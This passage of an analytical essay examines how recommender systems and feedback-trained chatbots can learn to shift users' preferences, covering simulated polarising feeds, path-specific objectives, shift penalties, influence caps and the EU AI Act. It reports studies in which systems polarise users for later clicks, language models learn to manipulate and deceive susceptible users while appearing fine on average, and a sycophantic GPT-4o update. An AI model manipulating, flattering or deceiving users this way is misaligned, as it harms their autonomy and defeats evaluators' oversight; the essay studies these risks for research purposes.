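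They examined the trained system over 10,000 runs with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the run, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the simulated posts could not polarise, got recommendations that suited their initial tastes. The system used the same strategy with users it was not trained on, including some with more extreme views.

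This is the clearest simulated case of a system that learns to move preferences. A strong left-wing user clicks on only one right-wing post in ten, so once the system has identified such a user, showing them right-wing posts makes little sense except as a way to make later left-wing posts more attractive. Under the bombers' test, the polarisation would count as intended. Yet the system does not represent anyone's politics. It records only how many posts it has shown a user from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It is therefore an example of the hard case, in which a system settles on posts because of their effect on opinion, although no part of it predicts that effect.

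Surprisingly, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the strategy earned a similar reward to a crude baseline that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has done best. This may be because the strategy gains only a few extra clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks from a strong left-wing user who never changed. Showing seven left-wing posts, then eight right-wing posts that raise the user's click rate to the maximum, then fifteen more left-wing posts would bring 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or about 15 clicks.

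Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising policy when harmless policies were nearly as good. The baseline doesn't quite establish that they were, because its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so it also polarises partisan users a little, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, a small advantage can be enough for an optimiser to select one policy over another, and gains far smaller than three clicks in thirty would matter to a platform with millions of users.

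The paper lists many limitations, including that real feeds have many sources, most of them not political, and that real users change for reasons unconnected with the feed. It suggests repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, longer runs, and effects on users that match the evidence more closely.

### Changing the objective

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated feed from Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, the recommender sees a sample of users, picks an article type for each, and earns a point per click. A click makes that type of user more loyal and so more likely to appear again. Seeing an article makes the user slightly more interested in its type, whether or not they click. Every ten steps, the best of twenty recommenders replace the worst.

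That selection stage normally compares recommenders on the clicks they get from users whose preferences they have helped to form. The path-specific objective instead compares them on the clicks they would get if users had the preferences they would have developed by default. Preferences are the delicate state, so a recommender gains no advantage from changing them, but it still benefits from winning loyal users.

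Across 100 runs with different random starting points, preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary selection, whichever of the three forecasts the researchers used. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. So changing the objective can reduce preference change with only small drawbacks, at least when a simulator can supply the forecast.

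Preferences still drifted, though, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender increases the drift even with no incentive to change preferences. If it always shows a user their favourite type of article, that type gets ten times as many boosts as it would from random recommendations. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the preferences in this simulation are not stable, and removing the incentive to change them is not enough to protect them.

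It is also unclear how much better off the simulated users were. The experiment measured how far their preferences had moved from where they started, but a smaller movement is an improvement only if the movement was unwelcome. In the ice-cream problem, the researchers could check the agent's behaviour against a penalty for pushing people into the river. They had no such check here, because they don't claim to know which changes in preference would be desirable.

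The experiment is also limited because each recommender in the population learns only from present clicks, and the pressure to change users comes from selection alone. It doesn't test the objective on a system that plans thirty posts ahead, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's. In theory, the objective should remove the incentive to change users there too. Their simulation would be a natural place to test this, because its polarising strategy is easy to recognise.

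### Assumptions about the user

In one of the two simulated feeds, seeing a kind of content makes users like it more, whereas in the other, seeing the other side's content makes users like their own side's more. If left-wing users instead came to like the right-wing posts they saw, the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned would be largely self-defeating. Each of these assumptions about people has some support in research on real people, and both may hold for different people or topics. But a recommender trained in either simulation has learned to exploit a rule written into that simulation.

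A third possibility is that users notice and resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which users click less once their opinions have moved too far from where they began. Each opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the opinions of people around them, and the post. Without a click, the post is left out and its weight is divided between the other two.

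Suppose a user has no social circle and an original opinion of 0, and her feed only recommends posts at 1. After each click, half of her new opinion comes from her original one, a quarter from her present one and a quarter from the post (weights invented for illustration). If she clicks every time, her opinion moves to 0.25, then to about 0.31, and settles at a third. Now suppose she halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is more than 0.2 away from the original. Every click takes her past that limit, so every click makes the next one half as likely. When she doesn't click, her opinion falls back towards 0.

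Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that under such conditions the chance of a click approaches zero, and the feed eventually stops influencing the user directly, though it can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. She also loses whatever she enjoyed about the posts, so the strategy suits her only if she cares enough about keeping her opinions.

The model contains no data on how people behave, but it does change a recommender's incentives. If drift reduces clicks, a system that plans ahead might get more clicks by recommending posts closer to the user's original opinion. The path from posts through opinion to clicks would still be there, so the system would still have an incentive to control opinion, but the incentive would be to keep opinions where they were.

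### Field experiments

Something like this can happen on real platforms only if feeds change people, and the results so far are mixed. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation didn't change detectably.

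Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on attitudes. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Some saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw fewer. On a 100-point scale, feelings towards the other party became about two points colder among those who saw more of these posts and about two points warmer among those who saw fewer.

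Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people's views on several current issues more conservative, although it didn't significantly change how they felt about the parties. Switching back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently in part because people kept following conservative activists they had begun to follow while the algorithm was on.

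These experiments show that the order of posts can change what people think, but not that any system learned to change it. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers chose which posts to promote. X's algorithm might favour the same posts because people react to them the same day, as the recommender in the ten-user example would if the provocative post brought more immediate clicks. Finding out would require comparing it with an algorithm trained on users whose opinions didn't change, which nobody outside the company can do. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' result also complicates any simple account of the path-specific default. If switching off an algorithm doesn't reverse its effects, observing people on a chronological feed shows how they will develop from now on, not how they would have developed without the algorithm.

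*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a large experiment from China. In the spring of 2022, a short-video platform ran a campaign to get people to go to bed, with short clips of twenty-eight celebrities reminding viewers that it was late. Between one and five in the morning, the platform gave these clips a higher score in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until one clip had appeared. The researchers followed 100,000 of those users and 100,000 others.

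The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole difference in late-night use came from the additional 16% or so who received one, their late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's.

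Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which they say had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. In their account, the reminders produced new clicks, and the system learned from these and then recommended more videos of related kinds. Consistent with this, games, anime and sport gained a larger share of the feeds, while civic news, cars and books lost some. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity content already watched. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't control, stayed the same.

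On this reading, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, as when a viewer finds a new channel and watches all of it. The experiment recorded how long people used the app and what they saw, but not what they liked or believed, so it can't rule out that some of them acquired a taste for celebrities from a friendly clip. The researchers consider one version of this, in which the clips worked as advertising, but think it unlikely to explain everything, because people became more likely to watch recommended videos in nearly all categories, including those unrelated to celebrities.

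Some of the supporting evidence is thin. The theory predicts the largest effects on people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are too small to be statistically significant. The reported near-doubling of late-night viewing is also startling for a single clip of less than thirty seconds, and would be more convincing if an experiment on another platform reproduced it.

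Even so, the experiment shows a practical problem with protecting preferences, because click records look the same whether a person discovers a taste they already had or acquires a new one. A path-specific objective that inferred preferences from clicks would treat the discovery as a change in the delicate state and not reward the recommender for it, even though recommenders are meant to help people find things they enjoy.

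### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

A recommender has little incentive to change its users slowly unless its training rewards later results. Companies publish little about whether their systems are trained this way. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) finds few well-documented real-world uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robots and language models. The recommender systems the survey describes in detail date from 2019 to 2021.

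The best documented system is YouTube's, which its engineers described in 2019. It learned to nominate videos for a separate model to rank. Its state was a summary of what the user had watched, and its reward included viewing over the following four to ten hours. One version increased watch time by 0.85% over the system it replaced, a substantial gain at YouTube's size. The design assumes that today's recommendation affects what the user will want next. But the engineers reported no test that varied the weight on later rewards, so Rawat concludes that nobody can tell whether looking ahead contributed to the gain. A correction for bias in the training data had a more visible effect, nearly tripling the nominations of videos from outside the top ranks.

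At Facebook, a reinforcement learning system took over some decisions about whether to send users notifications. The engineers chose this method because much of a notification's value comes long after it is sent. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, used another system to promote new products. In a one-week test, it raised page views of those products by 8.67% and sales by 18.03%. Taobao's system looked ahead by days, but each day's reward counted half as much as the previous day's, so clicks a week away counted less than 1% as much as clicks now. It also tracked each product's history rather than each user's, which makes it a poor candidate for a system that shapes its users' preferences.

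A reward horizon of hours or days seems too short to reward a gradual change in someone's politics, but it is long enough to reward changing their mood or making them want to watch one more video. The training process as a whole may also favour effects that take longer than the horizon set in the reward. Facebook's system retrained every day on data that its own decisions had helped to produce, and YouTube's engineers compared successive versions in live tests and built on the ones that did better. Population-based training, which involves this kind of selection, gave learners that optimised only for immediate reward an incentive to change their users. A week-long live test can favour whichever model changed people within the week, even if that model optimises only for the next click. It is not publicly known whether this has happened on a large platform.

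### Assistants trained on user feedback

Chatbots trained on their users' ratings raise the same problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users would reward manipulative or deceptive answers, and the models reliably learned to give them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all conversations would have looked fine. Further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

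As in the simulated feeds, the researchers decided in advance how users would react. The models learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had rather than create them. But they were selective, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which learned which users could be polarised and did not target the centrists.

An incident the following year showed that ratings from real users can also make a model's behavior worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

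*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A model trained on such ratings would therefore get more reward for answers that harden people's views of their quarrels. The experiments don't separate two possible paths to that reward. People may rate an answer highly because it has persuaded them that they are right, or simply because it is nice to hear.

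## Preference change without intention, and limits on effects

If people rate a flattering chatbot highly only because flattery is pleasant, a model trained on their ratings will keep making them more stubborn in their quarrels, even though their stubbornness doesn't improve its ratings. A path-specific objective can't prevent this, because it works by removing the incentive to change users' preferences, and here there is no such incentive. Nor can it help the users of a feed whose most popular posts happen to make people more extreme. The method protects users only if actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm their opinions, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

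Farquhar and colleagues use a distinction from computer security to explain where path-specific objectives are suitable. A system is secure if it withstands people who are trying to break it, and safe if it withstands ordinary use. For example, a website might make programmers type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes a project. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who means to delete the project, whereas a secret password would do both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are safe but not secure. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

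They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced by others in many different directions. The field experiments on X are some evidence against this, especially the one in which X's own algorithm made people's views on several issues more conservative.

A graph cannot show that opinions are stable. A single harmless-looking policy with bad results would disprove stability, but proving it would require checking every such policy, which nobody can do. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that proving stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They think stability is a reasonable assumption for a reward function on an isolated computer, but not for the opinions of users in the feed they simulated.

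### Two more versions of the ten users

Suppose the recommender's reward counts only immediate clicks, and the provocative post now gets 0.7 clicks while the neutral one gets 0.5. The recommender shows the provocative post, and eight of the ten users end up polarised, seven of them because of the post. Since users' opinions don't affect the reward, the recommender has no incentive or intention to change them. A path-specific objective would leave the scores at 0.7 and 0.5.

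Now keep the 0.7 and count later clicks as well.

| | Provocative post | Neutral post |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| Path-specific score, neutral default | 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| Polarised users out of ten | 8 | 1 |

With ordinary training, the recommender has an incentive to influence opinion and does influence it, which makes the influence intentional under Farquhar and colleagues' definition. The stricter tests of intention give differing results, as they did in the earlier variant with 0.6 immediate clicks. The path-specific objective removes the intention under all of these definitions, but the recommender still shows the same post and polarises the same seven people.

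Given these later clicks, an ordinary recommender shows the provocative post if it gets more than 0.15 immediate clicks, while a path-specific one shows it only above 0.50. Between 0.15 and 0.50, the path-specific objective protects seven people. Above 0.50, both recommenders show the post, and the new objective changes only the reason for showing it. How much the method would help on a real platform therefore depends on how often the posts that change people's preferences are ones they would have clicked on anyway.

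### When opinions carry information about clicks

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raised this difficulty before path-specific objectives existed. It examines the design that rewards a recommender for the clicks it would have got from users with their original opinions. The paper argues that this design can fail when the protected variable has *mutual information* with other variables that matter to the reward, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other.

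Mutual information doesn't require one variable to cause the other. In the version where only immediate clicks count, if ten users have seen the provocative post and ten the neutral one, nine of the twenty are polarised. Eight of those nine saw the provocative post, so the polarised users have averaged about 0.68 immediate clicks and the rest about 0.54. Users' opinions didn't cause those clicks. Clicks and polarisation are correlated because both depend on the post, so a system that increases clicks will also increase polarisation. Farquhar and colleagues call this an incentivised side effect and leave it for future work. Their example is a user who, given his existing beliefs, is most interested in the content that would radicalise him.

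In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a mobile game's algorithm tries to sell an expensive weapon by matching a new player with a stronger opponent who carries it. The player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. Suppose the game has a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more and works no better. The player learns from losing to either that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy one changes how the player ranks the weapons. If the algorithm has to predict purchases from the player's *original* ranking, it predicts a longsword sale in both cases so, as intended in this example, it has no incentive to pick the opponent with the flashy sword.

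In the next version of the example, a mace replaces the flashy sword. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to fight with one. Because the ranking and the skill always change together, the algorithm has no data on players who have learned to use a mace but kept the old ranking, and those are the players whose purchases it must predict. Its data fit two explanations equally well, that players buy the mace because they overrate it or because they now know how to use it. If the algorithm learns the second explanation, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps pushing the mace.

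More data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its plans for all players on this artist.

The same thing can happen to the ten users. Suppose the provocative post again gets 0.3 immediate clicks, and everyone who becomes polarised also learns the names and running jokes of the quarrel, while nobody else does. The records show that these people later click at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.4, but not whether the opinion or the inside knowledge is responsible. The designers treat only opinion as delicate. If their click model attributes the whole increase to opinion, the provocative post scores 0.75, below the neutral post's 0.95. If the model attributes it all to inside knowledge, the provocative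 post scores 1.10, as it did under ordinary training. It outscores the neutral post once the model attributes more than about 57% of the increase to knowledge, and no amount of data from these users would show the correct split.

Everitt and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in a reply under the post. They agreed that a variable isn't safe from influence merely because the agent has no incentive to control it, and said they had renamed their concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. The critics answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", since a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable. Both sides seem right, because the theorem about incentives holds for the graph as drawn, but in practice a learned click model computes the score, and it can reintroduce the forbidden influence through an unprotected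 variable.

Another commenter proposed also protecting the player's skill, and then any other channel that was discovered. He noted that each addition makes the system worse at its job, and that eventually it would be easier to pick opponents at random. He also pointed out that if every available post changes people's opinions, users' opinions will change whichever one the system chooses.

### Measuring the shift

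If removing an incentive doesn't guarantee a small effect, designers can try to limit the effect directly. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues set out to predict how a new recommender would change its users before deployment, and to penalise the recommender for causing changes outside a range they were prepared to trust.

The researchers start with a model of the user, trained on records of what past recommenders offered and what people chose. The model estimates a person's present preferences from their history, then uses an assumed rule for how people choose to predict their next choice. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer something to the simulated user, draw a choice from the model's prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat. The assumed rule matters because nobody observes preferences directly. The researchers found that a wrong rule made the predictions of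 choices worse, which an operator could check.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" doesn't try to say which preference changes are good. It names a few "safe shifts" and treats a large departure from them as suspicious. The crudest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural shift", which would ideally be how a person's tastes developed if they could see and take in everything on offer, without a recommender's narrow selection. Since nobody can do this, the paper instead uses the preferences that someone would develop with a random recommender.

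To measure a departure, they take the items that the user picked under the new recommender and ask how engaging the same items would have been for the person the user would otherwise have become:

*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*u*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup>)]

*u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the user's preferences at step *t*, *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup> is the preferences under the safe shift, and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the engagement from the chosen item. The penalised recommender maximises a weighted sum of engagement under actual, initial and natural preferences.

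They tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict under some tastes than others. This built Russell's worry into the simulation, because a recommender could do better by moving users towards the predictable tastes. The results below come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with the three terms weighted equally.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Sum |
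|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting its users' preferences into one small region, where they chose items that would not have interested them before. The recommender that looked one step ahead shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far, although it gained nothing from doing so. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both safe shifts. The penalised system unsurprisingly has the best sum, since it was trained to maximise that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company might disagree, since the penalised system's score of 5.28 is about 30% below the unpenalised system's 7.49 and lower even than the score of the system that looked one step ahead.

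In practice an operator would have only the learned user model. A penalised recommender trained entirely on this model still had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, so an operator would have ranked the two correctly while thinking the unpenalised one was about twice as good as it was.

In the ten-user example, the measure works better for detecting preference change than as a training objective. Suppose again that the provocative post gets 0.7 immediate clicks, with later clicks counted, and that nobody is polarised at the start. Measured from initial preferences, the provocative post's departure is 1.50 − 1.10 = 0.40 and the neutral post's is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the measure correctly flags the provocative post. But the training objective adds up three versions of engagement, and the provocative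 post leads by 1.50 to 0.95 with actual preferences, 1.10 to 0.90 with initial ones, and 1.325 to 1.125 with the preferences that random posts would produce. No choice of positive weights can make the neutral post win. The penalty counts a change in the user only as far as engagement depends on it, so, like a path-specific objective, it can't prevent the system from choosing a post that is also more popular with people who haven't changed.

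### Capping the shift

*Constructive Alignment*, from 2026, proposes a stricter limit called bounded influence. It compares the preferences θ<sub>*t*</sub> that a person is expected to have under the system's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>])

where *d* is some measure of distance. The policy is admissible only if Δ never exceeds a maximum at any step, which limits how fast people change, and if the sum over all steps stays within a budget, which limits how much they change in total. Clicks can't buy an exemption.

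Let θ be 1 for a polarised user and 0 for anyone else, with the neutral post as the baseline. Across the ten users, θ averages 0.8 after the provocative post and 0.1 after the neutral one, a difference of 0.7. Under a cap of 0.5 on this difference, the recommender cannot show everyone the provocative post, even though it would get 1.50 clicks instead of 0.95. This is the first design discussed here that protects people in that case.

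A cap doesn't protect all users. A recommender rewarded for clicks still gains 0.55 every time it shows the provocative post, so it will show the post as often as the cap allows. With a cap of 0.35, it would show the post to half its users. A cap limits the damage from an incentive without removing the incentive, and there is a good case for combining it with a path-specific objective.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss influence on individuals. In the earlier example, where each post polarises three people whom the other leaves alone, the average is 0.4 either way and the measured influence is zero, even though the choice of post affects what six people think. Comparing each person with how they would have been under the baseline, and then averaging the distances, would avoid this, but it requires knowing how the same person would have responded to both posts, which no experiment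 can reveal.

### Baselines, freezing and pandas

Every such limit needs a baseline, much as a path-specific objective needs a default, and the choice of baseline matters morally. *Constructive Alignment* allows the baseline to vary with context. For an educational system, the right comparison may be a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. The paper also concedes that a baseline of no intervention fails people who are already on a harmful course. If a user is becoming addicted, a limit measured from that course would restrict how much the recommender could help. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the "natural" baseline wasn't neutral either, since the preferences of users given random recommendations drifted in the opposite direction from those of users with trained recommenders.

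Carroll and colleagues warn that a penalty based only on distance from initial preferences can also give a system an incentive to stop people's preferences from changing, as with the steak recipes for the user who was becoming a vegetarian. Suppose the recommender of the ten users loses 2 points for each person who ends up polarised, and can also show a soothing post that gets 0.4 immediate clicks and leaves nobody polarised. The neutral post scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, because one of the ten becomes polarised anyway. The soothing post scores 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so the system shows it to prevent a change it did not cause. Preventing polarisation may be welcome, but the same arithmetic would lead the system to stop someone from losing an old prejudice. Penalising distance from the preferences people would have had under the neutral post removes this particular problem, because the soothing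 post is then penalised and the neutral post isn't.

Some changes are welcome even when the recommender causes them. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example in which a system shows up to five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks on the first panda post is won over and clicks on all the others. Five cat posts therefore bring about 0.97 expected clicks, and five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2. A system that has to ignore the change of opinion expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. The commenter presents this as a benefit, because the system puts less effort into manipulation. But the panda posts seem harmless, and the user has missed something he would have loved.

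### Preferences about preferences

The pandas and the polarising posts may differ in whether the user would want the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the predicted-clicks design, path-specific objectives and the penalties of Carroll and colleagues all fail to account for *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Some people enjoy having their tastes changed by what they watch. Ashton and Franklin hold that the only way to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome or manipulative ones is to learn the user's meta-preferences.

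The idea is familiar from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires from the second-order desires by which people endorse or reject them. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Brown argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behaviour, which reveals little about what people endorse. He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. In one example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents does not discover that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The question changes what she wants, and she has reason to be grateful for it.

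Platforms are badly placed to learn who their users want to become. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that the industry has largely given up on systems that use people's stated ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Ratings are hardly a full account of who people want to become, but they come closer than minutes watched.

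Users can try to show a recommender what they want through their behaviour, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models mathematically how difficult this is. Suppose a person at work opens a music app for something calm, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. She decides deliberately whether to start listening, but how long she continues depends on impulse. If she listens to the singer for an hour on average and to calm music for half an hour, she must turn the singer down more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for an algorithm that maximises listening. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. A button that only registered disapproval would make steering much easier. Shirali assumes that what the user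 wants stays fixed during a session, so the model concerns expressing a preference rather than protecting it from change.

Meta-preferences are not a reliable guide for designers, however. As Brown says, nobody is born with second-order desires, and people form some of their preferences only when someone asks about them. A feed that can make a person extreme can presumably also make him proud of being extreme. He will then endorse the change if the platform asks him afterwards, but if it asks beforehand, he may reject something he would later have valued.

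### When the standard moves too

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models this difficulty formally. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, but a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process has a family of them, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's present outlook and the system's actions can change θ. The same event can be good by one reward function and bad by another, and the system influences which of them the person will hold.

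Suppose a woman would rate an evening of opera 2 out of 10 today and an evening of television 6. After a year of opera, she would rate opera 9 and television 4. A system that changes her tastes in this way makes her worse off by her present ratings but much better off by her later ones. If the system is rewarded for her satisfaction at the end of the year, it has a strong incentive to change them. The same four ratings could describe a moderate whom a feed turns into an extremist, and the two cases would be mathematically identical.

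The 2024 paper argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. According to the summary in *Constructive Alignment*, each method implicitly favours the person's preferences at a different time. Imitating someone's past behaviour favours their earlier preferences, training on feedback favours the preferences they have after the interaction, and recommenders favour whatever engages them now.

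A cautious rule is to accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by *every* reward function the person might have. This rules out making the moderate extreme, but it also rules out the opera, since her present self prefers television by 6 to 2. Doing nothing always passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably lead to inaction much of the time. It suggests reflective endorsement instead, which means asking whether the person at the end of the process stands by what happened. But this standard rewards a thorough conversion, so it depends heavily on the separate cap on influence, and someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

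### Judging by intent or by effect

A good reason to judge recommenders by intent is that nobody then has to decide which opinions are harmful. A rule against harmful effects on opinion would require an authority to make that decision, and few people would trust either a platform or a government with that power. A rule against trying to change people's opinions also treats left and right alike, and engineers can follow it before launch by checking that no path in their model of the system runs from posts through opinion to reward.

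The rule also targets the part of the problem most likely to get worse. If a system is rewarded for changing people, training will find better ways to do it and replace those that stop working, and better training will make the system more effective at it. Side effects are under no such pressure to grow. And when the provocative post gets 0.7 clicks because people would rather read it, the recommender is supplying what people want to read, as a newsagent does. Forbidding that would stop people from reading what they choose because of what they might come to think.

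The first argument for judging by effect is that the seven people are just as polarised whether or not their polarisation was a reason for showing them the post. An operator who has seen the figures knows that this will happen and can prevent it by choosing differently. A manufacturer can't defend a poisonous paint by pointing out that nobody wanted the poison. Effects are also easier for outsiders to establish. Researchers have measured the effects of reordered feeds on people using only volunteers and a browser extension, while a finding about intent can depend on whether someone drew one or two nodes for clicks in the graph, and on which alternative policies they compared. A company that wanted to be cleared of intent could choose its graph accordingly, and the mace example shows that even an honest company could be mistaken.

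The case for limiting effects seems stronger when deciding whether a feed is fit to run. The absence of an incentive is a fact about a model of the system, but users are affected by what the real system does. The objection about authority is serious, but it also applies in part to a test of intent, because designers must still decide which states are delicate and which default to trust. Removing the incentive is still a worthwhile precaution, because limits on effects are hard to set well and a system with no incentive to push against them is less likely to find the gaps.

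### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law mentions both intention and effect. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices, and the original bans took effect on 2 February 2025 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). An amending regulation of July 2026 left them in force and added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The new bans concern sexual imagery made with AI and don't affect recommenders.

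The first of the original bans covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

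Purpose still matters despite the words "or the effect", because the ban covers only techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Showing people the posts they most like to click on is not subliminal, and it would be a stretch to call it purposefully manipulative or deceptive, so the ban probably wouldn't cover the recommender that polarises people while counting only immediate clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system, which showed partisans the other side's posts in order to get more clicks later, is a better candidate. Even there, the article doesn't specify whose purpose counts, and the engineers of such a system might have wanted only clicks.

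The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 on the banned practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. Carroll and colleagues similarly treat covertness as a condition of manipulation, and ordinary feeds may well meet that condition.

The other conditions would still be hard to meet. The ban covers distorted behaviour and harmful decisions, so it doesn't apply if only the seven users' opinions change, even if the recommender intended the change. If they vote differently or quarrel with their families, a regulator would have to show that the feed had impaired their judgement and that significant harm followed or was likely.
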